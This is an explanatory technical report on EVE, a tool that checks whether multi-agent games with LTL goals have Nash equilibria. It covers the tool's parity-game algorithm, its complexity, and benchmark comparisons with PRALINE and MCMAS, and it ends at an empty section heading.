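# EVE: a tool for checking Nash equilibria in multi-agent systems with temporal goals

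## What EVE checks and how a system is described to it

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, is a program for analysing systems in which several agents interact, each with its own goal. A user describes the agents and their goals, and EVE checks whether the agents have a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of behaviour for each agent such that none could do better by changing only its own behaviour. EVE can also check whether a given property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. The general task is called rational verification. Julian Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Michael Wooldridge, computer scientists who did much of the work at the University of Oxford, presented the program in 2018 and published the full theory behind it in 2020.

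### From model checking to equilibria

Rational verification grew out of model checking, an automatic method for finding out whether a system behaves as its designer intends. A model checker works on a finite model of the system, essentially a graph whose nodes are the system's possible states and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. An infinite path through the graph is a run, one possible complete history of the system. The designer writes down a requirement, for instance that the system never crashes, and the model checker determines whether it holds on every run, or on at least one.

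In a multi-agent system, many of the arrows stand for choices, made by agents acting for different owners whose aims may clash. An ordinary model checker treats every combination of choices alike. In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) objected that some possible behaviours will never occur because no set of rational choices leads to them. Their example of what ordinary model checking misses is sniping on eBay, where auctions have a fixed deadline and bidders therefore wait until the last possible moment. A designer who studied only which sequences of bids the rules permit, and not what bidders want, would have no reason to expect sniping.

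Checking all runs of a system and checking only its equilibria can give opposite results. *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification* (Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2017) describes three processes in a ring that pass a token around. Only the process holding the token may enter the "critical region", a part of the program that one process at a time may occupy, and it may stay there for any length of time. In some runs, one process stays in the region forever and the other two starve, meaning that they never get another turn, so a model checker looking for starvation would report a fault. But if each process has the goal of being without the token infinitely often, no equilibrium contains starvation. A process that kept the token forever would fail to meet its goal, and it could have met that goal, whatever the others did, by leaving the region whenever its turn came.

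All this assumes that the agents are rational. In the doctoral thesis *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, Najib (2019) grants that perfect rationality describes people poorly. The assumption fits programs better, since their designers can in principle build them to act rationally. Najib adds, though, that computing equilibria takes so much computation that some weaker notion may be preferable for agents with limited resources.

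### Games, goals and strategies

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) set the problem up as a concurrent game in *Automated temporal equilibrium analysis*. The game has finitely many players and states, including a starting state. In each state, every player has some actions available. All players choose at once, and a transition function maps the current state and their joint choice to exactly one next state. Play continues forever. A label on each state lists the basic facts true in it, such as "robot 1 is at the far corner".

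Linear Temporal Logic, or LTL, is the language for statements about runs. Amir Pnueli proposed it for specifying programs in 1977. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬):

- G, "always": G ¬crash says that the system never crashes.
- F, "eventually": F arrived says that the robot arrives sooner or later.
- X, "next": X green says that the light is green one step from now.
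- U, "until": waiting U served says that the client waits at every step until service comes, and that service does come.

Operators can be combined, as in G F p, which means that at every moment p will eventually happen, so p happens infinitely often. Most of the goals in EVE's examples have this form.

Each player i has one LTL formula, γi, as its goal. The player prefers any run that satisfies γi to any run that doesn't and is otherwise indifferent, so it gains nothing from nearly meeting the goal or from meeting it sooner.

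A strategy is a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule that gives the player's action in each one, and a rule that updates the internal state based on the actions all players have just taken. For LTL goals on a finite game, whatever a player can achieve by remembering the whole past, it can also achieve with some finite machine. Because the machine reads actions and not only the states of the game, a player can distinguish two joint choices that lead to the same state.

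Strategies are deterministic, so a profile of strategies, one per player, determines a single run. Each goal is either met or failed on that run, so a player whose goal is met has nothing to gain by changing strategy. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player whose goal fails could meet it by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

Whether a game has a Nash equilibrium can depend on the players' goals. In a version of matching pennies, one of the University of Oxford's example games for EVE, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails every round. Alice's goal is for the coins to match infinitely often, and Bob's is for them to differ infinitely often. If Alice always shows heads and Bob alternates, both achieve their goals, so their strategies form an equilibrium. If the goals concerned only the first round, there would be no equilibrium, because whoever lost that round could have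 won it by showing the other side.

### The three questions

For Non-Emptiness, EVE checks whether a game has any Nash equilibrium. If it has none, the system is unstable, because whichever strategies the agents choose, at least one of them would prefer to switch. E-Nash and A-Nash also take an LTL formula φ as input. For E-Nash, EVE checks whether φ holds on the run of some equilibrium, and for A-Nash, whether φ holds on the run of every equilibrium.

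A small file-sharing game, which Wooldridge and colleagues took from earlier work by Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, shows how E-Nash and A-Nash differ. At each step, two agents choose whether to upload or download, and a download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading. Both agents want to download successfully infinitely often. If they take turns, both succeed, and this is an equilibrium. If both try to download forever, neither succeeds, but this is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to uploading would help only the other. So for the property "agent 1 downloads successfully infinitely often", the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

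A procedure for E-Nash also settles A-Nash, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium satisfies ¬φ. In a game without equilibria, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property, so it is prudent to run Non-Emptiness first. Gao and colleagues reduce E-Nash to Non-Emptiness by adding two players to the game, one who controls a new variable p and one who controls a new variable q. The first new player has the goal "φ, or p equals q at the start", and the second has the goal "φ, or p differs from q at the start". If φ holds, both achieve their goals. If φ fails, they are playing a single round of matching pennies, and the loser could have won by choosing the other initial value. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ. EVE itself uses a more direct method.

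Besides answering yes or no, EVE can synthesise strategies by constructing a machine for each player so that the machines together form an equilibrium. When the answer to E-Nash is yes, these strategies produce a run on which φ holds. When the answer to A-Nash is no, they form an equilibrium in which φ fails, which is a counterexample.

### Describing a system in SRML

Drawing the graph of a game by hand is impractical for all but tiny systems, so EVE takes its input in the Simple Reactive Modules Language (SRML), a subset of a language used by the model checkers MOCHA and PRISM. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge adopted SRML in *From model checking to equilibrium checking* (2017) because earlier research on equilibria relied on highly abstract models, some distance from what a programmer would write.

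An SRML description has one module for each player. Each module lists the true-or-false variables that it alone controls and its guarded commands. A guarded command consists of a condition, called the guard, and an assignment of values to the module's variables. Commands marked "init" set the starting values, and those marked "update" change them from then on. A module may carry out a command's assignment when its guard is true. If several guards are true, the player's strategy determines which command the module carries out. If none is true, the variables keep their values. All modules act simultaneously. The state of the game is the combination of all the variables' values, so ten modules with one variable each can describe a graph of up to 1,024 states.

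The main worked example is a gossip protocol. Large distributed systems often keep several copies of the same data, each in the care of a replica manager, a program that serves clients and from time to time exchanges "gossip" messages with other managers so that the copies stay up to date. In the model by Gutierrez and colleagues, the first manager controls a single variable, s1, which is true while it serves clients and false while it gossips. It has three update commands, in which s1′ stands for the value of s1 at the next step:

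| Guard | Assignment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1′ := true | carry on serving |
| s1 | s1′ := false | switch to gossiping |
| ¬s1, and at least one other manager is gossiping | s1′ := true | go back to serving |

A serving manager can either keep serving or start gossiping, because the first two commands share a guard. A manager that gossips while another is gossiping must return to serving. One that gossips alone has no command available and waits. With two managers, this gives four states and nine transitions: four from the state where both serve, two from each state where only one serves, and one from the state where both gossip. The first manager's goal is to gossip infinitely often, written G F ¬s1, and the other managers have the same goal for their own variables.

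EVE checked whether this system has an equilibrium in which all managers gossip for ever (an E-Nash question) and found that it has none. It also found that in every equilibrium at least one manager serves clients infinitely often (an A-Nash question). Both results hold for all runs, not just equilibria, because once all the managers are gossiping, the third command sends every one of them back to serving at the next step. An ordinary model checker would therefore have confirmed both properties.

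Rationality affects whether the managers keep gossiping. The rules permit a run on which every manager serves for ever and the copies diverge. This run is not an equilibrium, because any manager can secure its own goal, whatever the others do, by switching to gossip whenever it is serving. In every equilibrium, therefore, all the managers keep gossiping. Gutierrez and colleagues chose the protocol, along with a second case study, to measure EVE's performance, not to present a discovery about distributed systems.

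To run such a check, a user describes the modules and goals in a text file and starts EVE with the letter n, e or a to select one of the three problems, according to the code repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*. The University of Oxford's *EVE Online* runs the same checks in a web browser, with a limit of 300 seconds per run.

### Where EVE came from

In 2010 Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig posed the problem of rational synthesis, which is to construct a system so that a desired property holds when its components play an equilibrium. In 2015 Toumi, Gutierrez and Wooldridge presented EAGLE, the Oxford group's first tool. Its users supply the agents, their goals and a strategy for each agent, and EAGLE reports whether the strategies form an equilibrium. The goals are written in CTL, a relative of LTL that can describe branching futures. In the file-sharing game, for example, EAGLE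 can confirm that two agents who always download are in equilibrium. It can also confirm that two agents who keep alternating between uploading together and downloading together are not, since either would achieve its goal by getting out of step. EAGLE does not search for strategies, and checking given ones is considerably easier than finding out whether any equilibrium exists.

Wooldridge and colleagues named rational verification and stated the problem in general form in 2016. A year later Gao and colleagues tried to carry it out with MCMAS, an existing model checker for multi-agent systems. They translated SRML games into a simpler kind of game, in which players may set their variables freely in every round, and ran experiments with two players. MCMAS found answers within ten minutes for systems with a few dozen states. It handled as many as ten thousand states only when "next" was the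 only temporal operator in the goals. Gao and colleagues judged this too slow for systems of industrial size.

EVE, part of Najib's doctoral research under Gutierrez and Wooldridge, replaced the borrowed model checker with a purpose-built algorithm based on parity games. The four authors presented it at ATVA, a conference on automated verification, in 2018, and the 2020 article in *Artificial Intelligence* added the full proof that the algorithm is correct. Gutierrez has since moved to the University of Sussex and is listed on its *Foundations of Software Systems (FoSS)* page as a senior lecturer in computer science and AI.

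## How EVE decides whether an equilibrium exists

EVE searches for a run that an equilibrium could produce, because it cannot try every strategy profile. Even a small game has infinitely many profiles, since a strategy may have any finite number of internal states. On the run of an equilibrium, players who meet their goals have no reason to change strategy. If a player misses its goal, the other players must be able to keep it from that goal wherever it might leave the run. Algorithm 1 in the 2020 article by Gutierrez and colleagues finds such a run or establishes that none exists.

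### Turning goals into numbered states

Whether a player can still reach an LTL goal may depend on the past as well as on the current state of the game. A player with the goal F p has already succeeded if p was true at an earlier step, even if p is false in the current state. To track this history, EVE builds a deterministic parity automaton for each goal. This is a finite machine that reads the labels of a run state by state and changes its own internal state by a fixed rule. Each internal state has a number called its priority. The automaton accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and it accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the goal.

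For simple goals, two internal states are enough:

| Goal | Internal states and priorities | Why the numbers work |
|---|---|---|
| F p | "p not yet seen" 1, "p seen" 2 | once p occurs, the automaton stays at 2 for ever |
| G F p | "p just false" 1, "p just true" 0 | if p keeps returning, so does 0, the smallest number |
| F G p | "p just false" 1, "p just true" 2 | if p eventually stays true, 1 stops occurring |

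Whether a run satisfies a parity condition depends only on the priorities that occur infinitely often, so no finite beginning of the run affects the result. The automaton's state stores whatever information about the past is still relevant.

The automaton has to be deterministic because it runs while the players are still choosing. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if at least one series of choices among them meets its acceptance condition. For F G p, it could guess the moment from which p stays true, but in a game the players' later choices might prove the guess wrong. EVE uses an existing program, LTL2BA, to translate each goal into a nondeterministic automaton, which it then converts into a deterministic one. Each step can increase the size exponentially, so for a goal γ of length |γ|, the final automaton may have as many as 2^(2^|γ|)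 states, though only 2^|γ| priorities.

EVE then runs all the automata alongside the game. A state of the combined game has the form (s, q1, …, qn), where s is a state of the original game and qi is the current state of player i's automaton. When the players make a joint choice, s changes as in the original game, and every automaton reads the label of s and updates its state. Player i's priority in the combined state is the priority of qi. The result is a parity game with many players, in which each player assigns its own priorities to the same states and wants the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even.

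By Theorem 1, the combined game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. The automata track the run without affecting it, so the players have the same actions and strategies in both games. A strategy profile produces the same run in both, except that the combined game adds the automata's states, so the same players achieve their goals. Any change of strategy that would help a player in one game would therefore help that player in the other.

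### Where the others can stop a player

EVE next goes through the 2^n possible sets W of players who meet their goals, where n is the number of players. For each player j outside W, the algorithm needs j's punishment region, which is the set of states from which the other players can make j fail whatever j does.

EVE finds player j's punishment region by solving a parity game between two sides. All the players except j merge into Player 0, and j becomes Player 1. At a state s, Player 0 picks an action for everyone but j. Play then moves to an intermediate position that records s and these actions, where j picks its own action, which determines the next state. Both positions receive j's priority for s, plus one. Adding one swaps even and odd priorities, so Player 0 wins exactly when j's original condition fails. By Theorem 2, j's punishment region consists of the states of the combined game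 from which Player 0 can win.

Letting j reply to the others' choice is valid even though everyone acts at once in the original game. A punishment must work against every strategy j could adopt, and one of those strategies makes the best reply at every step. The punishing players cannot surprise j by randomising, because strategies in this setting are deterministic.

The winning side in a two-player parity game needs no memory, which is one reason EVE converts the goals. A punishment is then a table that lists an action for each punishing player in each state. With LTL goals, players do need memory, as Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 conference talk. EVE solves the two-player games with PGSolver, an existing program for parity games. Since a player's punishment region doesn't depend on W, EVE can compute it once and reuse it for all the other guesses.

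### Which runs belong to an equilibrium

A sequence of joint choices is punishing-secure for player j if, at every step, whenever j takes a different action and the other players take the ones the sequence prescribes, the next state lies in j's punishment region. According to Theorem 3, a game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if some sequence of joint choices eventually repeats forever and is punishing-secure for every player whose goal fails on it.

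Every equilibrium yields such a sequence. Suppose that player j fails in an equilibrium but could, at some step, have moved the game to a state outside its punishment region. From that state, the other players have no strategies that guarantee j fails, so j has some way to succeed against the strategies they are playing. Player j could then have followed the run up to that step, changed its action and reached its goal, which contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium.

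The converse holds because the players can use punishment as a threat. Each player follows the sequence as long as the others do. If player j departs from it, the others switch to the punishment against j. The game is then in j's punishment region, so j fails. The moves before the switch can't change this, because parity conditions ignore any finite beginning.

The file-sharing game from the previous section can serve as an illustration. Suppose that agent 2 uploads at every step while agent 1 alternates between downloading and uploading. Agent 1 downloads successfully infinitely often, and agent 2 never does. Agent 2 could download at a step when agent 1 is uploading, and it would get one file. Agent 1 would notice and from then on only download, so agent 2 would never succeed again, and one success is not infinitely many. Strategies that include this threat form an equilibrium. (The threat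 may cost agent 1 its own goal, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not ask whether a player would really want to carry out a punishment.)

The argument relies on strategies that depend on the players' actions as well as the game's states. Suppose three players each have a button, and the state shows only that somebody has pressed one. If deviations by players 1 and 3 require different punishments, player 2 can't tell from the state which to use. If the actions are visible, player 2 can identify the deviator as whoever did not take the prescribed action. The strategies don't need to handle two players deviating at once, because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

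For a given W, EVE prunes the combined game. It deletes every state that is outside the punishment region of at least one player not in W. It also deletes every joint choice in which the other players' actions would let some player j outside W reach a state outside j's region, even if j behaves as prescribed in that choice. The remaining runs are exactly those that are punishing-secure for every player outside W.

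### Finding a run that satisfies everyone in W

Finally, EVE looks for a run through the pruned game that satisfies the parity conditions of all the players in W. Each condition turns the pruned game into a parity automaton, and these automata differ only in their priorities. EVE could combine them into a single parity automaton, but that may cause another exponential increase in size.

A Streett condition, a different kind of acceptance condition, avoids the increase. It consists of pairs of sets of states (E, C), and a run satisfies it if, for every pair, the run either visits E only finitely often or visits C infinitely often. Any parity condition translates directly into this form, with one pair for each odd priority. E contains the states with that priority, and C contains the states with a smaller even priority. Together, the pairs require that whenever an odd priority recurs forever,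 some smaller even priority does too, which means the smallest recurring priority must be even. To impose the conditions of several players at once, EVE only has to combine their lists of pairs.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a Streett automaton accepts any run. A standard method looks for a group of states, reachable from the start, that a run could circle through for ever. If the group contains states from some E but none from the matching C, the method deletes those E states and searches again among the rest. Each repetition removes at least one state, so the search soon ends. If a group passes the test for every pair, the automaton accepts a run that reaches the group and then loops through all of it. This run has the eventually repeating form that Theorem 3 requires.

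The answer to Non-Emptiness is yes if EVE finds a run for some W, and no otherwise. The search ensures that the players in W achieve their goals, but it does not check that the others fail. The answer is still correct, because a player outside W that achieves its goal has no reason to deviate either.

### A worked example

A small game, invented for this report, illustrates the algorithm. Two players each choose a or b at the start. The game then moves permanently to a state where p is true if their choices match, or to one where q is true if they differ. Player 1 has the goal F p and player 2 has the goal F q.

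Each goal has a two-state automaton like the one in the table above, with priority 1 before the player's letter has appeared and 2 afterwards. The combined game has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, but only five can occur. These are the start state, two states for p and two for q. There are two for each letter because an automaton registers a label one step after the game reaches it.

Player 1's punishment region contains the two q states, where p can never come true. It does not contain the start, because in the two-player game for player 1, player 2 moves first and player 1 can match that choice. Player 2's region likewise contains the two p states but not the start, since player 2 can always choose the letter that player 1 did not. Any W that leaves out a player therefore fails, because EVE would have to delete the start. If W contains both players, EVE deletes nothing, but no run visits both p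 and q, so this W fails too and the game has no equilibrium.

Suppose player 1 also has a third action, c, which leads to p whatever player 2 does. The start then joins player 2's punishment region, because player 1 can move first with c and no reply by player 2 avoids p. Player 1's punishment region does not change.

| W, the players assumed to succeed | Original game | With action c |
|---|---|---|
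| neither | fails: the start is in neither region | fails: the start is not in player 1's region |
| player 1 | fails: the start is not in player 2's region | succeeds |
| player 2 | fails: the start is not in player 1's region | fails for the same reason |
| both | fails: no run visits both p and q | fails for the same reason |

With W = {1}, EVE deletes the q states. It also deletes every joint choice at the start in which player 1 plays a or b, because player 2 could mismatch either one. The remaining choices, in which player 1 plays c, lead to p, where player 1's priority settles at 2, so the search succeeds. Player 2 loses in this equilibrium and cannot win by changing its strategy.

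The example also shows why deleting states alone is not enough. If both players choose a, the game passes through the same states as when player 1 chooses c. But strategies that both begin with a are not in equilibrium, because player 2 could switch to b and reach q.

### Strategies, E-Nash and A-Nash

Once EVE has determined that an equilibrium exists, it has nearly everything it needs to construct the equilibrium strategies. The Streett search supplies the run, and the two-player parity games supply the punishments. In the construction by Gutierrez and colleagues, each player's strategy is a machine whose internal state records the current state of the combined game, the current position in the repeating sequence of joint choices, and which player, if any, has deviated. Until someone deviates, the machine gives its player's next action in the sequence. After a deviation, it gives its player's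 part in punishing the deviator. The machine only needs to record deviations by players outside W, since the players in W already achieve their goals.

In the example with action c, the strategies are very simple. Player 1 plays c, player 2 may play either letter, and their later moves make no difference. Choosing c is the only punishment needed. In the file-sharing example, by contrast, agent 1's machine has to remember that agent 2 has deviated, so that it can stop uploading for good.

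For E-Nash, EVE changes only the Streett search, adding one more automaton for the property φ so that the run must satisfy φ as well as the goals of the players in W. This is more direct than the reduction Gao and colleagues used, which adds two players who play matching pennies. Non-Emptiness is the special case in which φ is true on every run.

For A-Nash, EVE runs the E-Nash procedure on ¬φ and reverses the answer. In the game with action c, EVE would report that F p holds in every equilibrium. The original version has no equilibrium, so EVE would report the same for both F p and ¬F p, since each holds vacuously.

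### What the procedure costs

Converting the goals to automata accounts for most of the computation. In the worst case, the number of states in the combined game, S, is the number of states in the original game multiplied by 2^(2^|γi|) for every player i, where |γi| is the length of player i's goal. A goal of length 4 can multiply S by 65,536, and a goal of length 5 by more than four billion. Many goals stay far below these upper limits. For example, F p has length 2, so its limit is 16 states, but the automaton above has two.

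Gutierrez and colleagues give the running time of the whole algorithm as

2^n · n · (S² · S^(2^|γ1| + … + 2^|γn|) + S).

The factor 2^n is the number of possible sets W, and n is the number of players whose punishment regions the algorithm may need for each set. The large term in the brackets is the time for solving a parity game with Zielonka's algorithm, which rises steeply with the number of priorities. The last S stands for the Streett search, which takes polynomial time. When EVE stores the punishment regions, it solves only n parity games in total, but it may still have to run the Streett search 2^n times.

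EVE's total running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals and exponential in the number of players. For fixed goals, it is polynomial in the number of states of the original game, although the degree can be very high. A faster parity game solver would lower the degree. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) notes that quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games, whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial, have existed since 2017. They would not change EVE's complexity class, because the combined game can already be doubly exponential in size.

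No algorithm can do fundamentally better than EVE's on all inputs, because Non-Emptiness with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete for games with only two players, and for compact descriptions such as SRML, where a short text can describe a very large graph.

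Earlier methods had the same worst-case complexity but were more complicated. They built an alternating parity automaton over infinite trees and tested whether it accepts any tree. A tree can represent all the ways play might continue, with a branch for each possible choice, so the automaton has to handle the intended run and all possible departures from it together. Algorithm 1 handles them separately by first computing the punishment regions, which account for the departures, and then searching for a single run. This lets EVE use programs that other researchers had already developed for LTL and parity games.

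## How EVE performed against PRALINE and MCMAS

EVE is a Python program built around the two existing tools from the previous section, LTL2BA for the automata and PGSolver for the parity games. Gutierrez and colleagues compared it with PRALINE and MCMAS, two earlier programs that can also look for Nash equilibria, in two experiments. They ran a third experiment on EVE alone. The three programs allow players different kinds of strategies, which affects both their speed and their answers:

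| Program | Goals | What a strategy can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | LTL formulas | all past states and actions |
| PRALINE | long-run payoffs, including "infinitely often" goals | all past states |
| MCMAS | formulas of Strategy Logic | the current state only |

### PRALINE and the suspect game

Romain Brenguier wrote PRALINE, in which users give each player a whole-number payoff for every state. Each player tries to maximize the highest payoff it receives infinitely often. If the payoffs are only 0 and 1, this is a Büchi goal, such as G F p, where the player wants to visit the set of states with payoff 1 infinitely often.

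An example on LSV's *PRALINE* page has two mobile phones that choose how much power to transmit with. More power improves a phone's signal but uses energy and interferes with the other phone. In one equilibrium, both phones settle at level 1, each with a payoff of 110. If the user then moves phone 1 to level 2, its payoff rises to 131. PRALINE identifies phone 1 as the suspect and has phone 2 raise its power too, after which phone 1's payoff falls to 94 and stays there. Phone 1's brief gain does not count because it does not recur.

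PRALINE's method comes from Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*. To test whether a run could come from an equilibrium, they construct a "suspect game" between two new players, Adam and Eve (unrelated to the program EVE). At each step, Eve proposes an action for every original player, and Adam picks the next state. If Adam picks the state that Eve's proposal leads to, the list of suspects stays the same. If he picks another state, only the players who could have caused it by changing their own action remain on the list. Eve wins if no player who stays on the list forever does better than on the run being tested. That run belongs to an equilibrium if Eve can propose it step by step and still win whenever Adam departs from it. The list is necessary because PRALINE's players, unlike EVE's, see only states and so may not know who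 deviated.

Gutierrez and colleagues partly attribute EVE's speed to avoiding the suspect game, whose size is exponential in the number of players. Bouyer and colleagues prove that the suspect game is only polynomially larger than the original game, provided that the original is written out with one entry for every state and joint choice. The two statements are compatible because this list is also exponential in the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint choices in a single state. EVE's parity games grow in the same way, since they have a position for each combination of the punishing players' actions, but EVE avoids the extra work of tracking suspects.

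### MCMAS and memoryless strategies

*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extended the model checker MCMAS to Strategy Logic, which adds strategies to LTL. A formula can require that a strategy x with some property exists, and can assign x to a particular agent. Users can therefore write the existence of a Nash equilibrium as a formula and check it.

MCMAS evaluates a formula starting with its smallest parts. For each part, it computes every pair of a state and a choice of strategies that makes the part true. It stores these sets of pairs as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that can often represent huge sets of true-or-false combinations compactly. The strategies are memoryless, meaning that each one assigns a single action to every state. Čermák and colleagues chose this restriction because their tool also covers agents with incomplete information, and no algorithm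 can check formulas for such agents in general if strategies have memory.

In their own tests, the number of strategies limited the tool more than the number of states. MCMAS took 768 seconds to check a protocol with 17 participants and 9.4 million reachable states. It also solved a cake-cutting problem, in which the formula refers to Nash equilibria, for two agents and a cake of size two. With a cake of size three there were only 29 reachable states, but the BDDs grew to around a billion nodes and the check failed. (This task is harder than finding an equilibrium, because the tool also had to devise the rules for cutting the cake.)

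### Two protocols with up to eight players

For the first experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues used the gossip protocol described earlier and a replica-control protocol, with two to eight players in each. They stopped any run that took longer than 7,200 seconds.

The replica-control protocol adapts Gifford's 1979 voting scheme for keeping two processes from reading or writing the same data at once. The players wait in a queue. In state q1, player 1 requests access and the others vote. If a majority of all players vote yes, the game moves to q0, where player 1 has access. Otherwise it moves to q2, where player 2 requests access, and so on. The last player in the queue always gets access. After q0, the game returns to q1. Each player's goal is to have its request granted infinitely often.

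The E-Nash question was whether there is some equilibrium in which the data is never updated, and the A-Nash question was whether every player gets access infinitely often in all equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues report no for the first and yes for the second. The first answer holds on every run, because the queue always leads back to q0. The second does not follow from the rules they describe. Suppose there are three players and all always vote no. Player 1 never gets access and cannot change this alone, because the other two decide on its request. The same is true of player 2, and player 3 already achieves its goal, so this is an equilibrium. The model they ran may contain rules that the article leaves out.

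The table gives the times in seconds for Non-Emptiness, with a dash where a program ran out of time:

| Players | Gossip: EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS | Replica control: EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 10.1 | – | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,729 |
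| 6 | 16.6 | 255 | – | 5.87 | 94.4 | – |
| 7 | 203 | 5,156 | – | 32.8 | 2,160 | – |
| 8 | 4,697 | – | – | 167 | – | – |

MCMAS was the fastest with two or three players, but in the gossip protocol its time rose from 0.02 seconds with three players to 761 seconds with four. Such a jump is unsurprising given how quickly the number of memoryless strategies grows. Each manager has a choice in the half of the states where it is serving. With three managers, each has 4 such states and therefore 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which gives 4,096 profiles. With four managers, each has 2⁸ = 256 strategies, which gives more than four billion profiles.

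EVE was 25 times as fast as PRALINE on the gossip protocol with seven players and 66 times as fast on replica control. But EVE took 23 times as long on the gossip protocol with eight players as with seven. At that rate, nine players would take about 30 hours.

The gaps were larger for E-Nash and A-Nash. On the gossip protocol with four players, EVE solved E-Nash in 3.5 seconds, PRALINE in 548 and MCMAS in 3,258. This comparison is less even, because only EVE supports these questions directly. For the other two programs, Gutierrez and colleagues used a reduction to Non-Emptiness that adds two players, so a four-player problem became a six-player one. The extra players seem to account for most of PRALINE's slowdown. Whenever PRALINE finished, its E-Nash time was within a factor of three of its Non-Emptiness time for the same protocol with two more players. On replica control, E-Nash with five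 players took it 1,547 seconds and Non-Emptiness with seven took 2,160. A version of PRALINE that supported E-Nash directly might therefore have come much closer to EVE's times.

Gutierrez and colleagues report that PRALINE and MCMAS struggled and timed out on games with more than 100 edges (possible transitions), while EVE handled up to 6,000. The 100-edge limit is roughly right for PRALINE on E-Nash and A-Nash, but PRALINE solved Non-Emptiness on a gossip game with 2,187 edges. EVE's figure of 6,000 applies only to Non-Emptiness. On E-Nash and A-Nash, EVE timed out at 2,187 edges.

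The researchers who built EVE also chose the test cases and translated them from SRML into the other programs' input languages. They acknowledge that this translation can make a description exponentially longer, but argue that the comparison is still fair because EVE has to expand the SRML description as well. PRALINE does not accept LTL goals, so they included the time spent converting the goals in its running time. The goals in both protocols are short and require something to happen infinitely often, which suits PRALINE. The experiment therefore shows how the programs perform with more players, but very little about how EVE performs on the complicated LTL goals that PRALINE cannot take.

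### When merging equivalent states changes the answer

In the second experiment, the programs gave different answers about whether an equilibrium exists. The example, from *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018), has three players. Player 1 wants p to be true eventually (F p), player 2 wants q to be true eventually (F q), and player 3 wants neither ever to be true.

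Players 1 and 2 each begin by choosing a or b. If their letters match, neither p nor q can ever become true, and player 3 achieves its goal. If the letters differ, player 3 picks one of the other two as its opponent for a second round, in which player 3 and the opponent each choose a letter. If these letters differ, the opponent achieves its goal, and if they match, only player 3 does. The player not picked cannot achieve its goal.

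The game has an equilibrium in which every player starts with a and players 1 and 2 both fail. If player 1 switches to b, player 3 takes player 2 as its opponent, and player 1 has no chance. If player 2 switches, player 3 takes player 1 as its opponent. Neither can gain by switching, but only because player 3 knows which of them switched.

In one version of the game, a switch by player 1 leads to state s1 and a switch by player 2 leads to a different state, s1′. The same facts are true in both states, and every joint choice has the same result in both, so they are bisimilar. Ordinary model checkers routinely merge such states to save memory, which is safe for them because bisimilar systems satisfy the same LTL formulas.

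If players see only states, however, merging s1 and s1′ removes the equilibrium. Player 3 can no longer tell who switched, so it has to pick the same opponent in either case. That opponent can then achieve its goal by switching in the first round and choosing a different letter from player 3's in the second. There is no other equilibrium, because if the second round makes p or q true, player 3 could have prevented it by choosing the other letter, and if it makes neither true, player 3's opponent could have succeeded by choosing the other letter.

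If players also see actions, player 3 still knows who switched after the merger, so the equilibrium remains. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* proves more generally that when strategies depend on actions, a profile is an equilibrium in one game exactly when it is an equilibrium in any bisimilar game with the same goals.

To time the programs, Gutierrez and colleagues enlarged both versions by adding layers of states. They set a limit of 3,600 seconds. The table shows whether each program found an equilibrium and how long it took:

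| Version | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states | 9 | yes, 3.4 s | yes, 3.8 s | yes, 0.8 s |
| Separate states | 12 | yes, 7.5 s | yes, 8.9 s | no, 65 s |
| Separate states | 51 | yes, 1,314 s | yes, 1,564 s | timed out |
| Merged states | 14 | yes, 7.5 s | no, 8.5 s | no, 273 s |
| Merged states | 50 | yes, 656 s | no, 790 s | timed out |

On games with three players and more states, EVE and PRALINE took similar times, and PRALINE was slightly faster on a merged game with eight states. EVE had a large lead in the first experiment, where the number of players grew.

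On the merged games, EVE reports that an equilibrium exists and PRALINE reports that none does. Both are correct because the two programs allow different strategies. MCMAS finds no equilibrium in the version with 12 separate states for a different reason. One exists there even if players see only states, but they need memory to play it. A player without memory cannot respond to a deviation from several steps earlier unless the current state still shows who deviated.

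Which answer is more useful depends on the system. Gutierrez and colleagues prefer strategies that can depend on the players' actions, because designers can then replace a component with an equivalent one, or simplify a model, without changing its equilibria. Bouyer and colleagues argue that participants in distributed systems often see only the effects of one another's actions. For such a system, EVE could report an equilibrium that relies on a threat nobody can carry out. Bisimilar games would also have the same equilibria if strategies depended only on the facts true in each state, and not on the states themselves. With those strategies, neither version of the three-player game has an equilibrium.

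### Two robots on a grid

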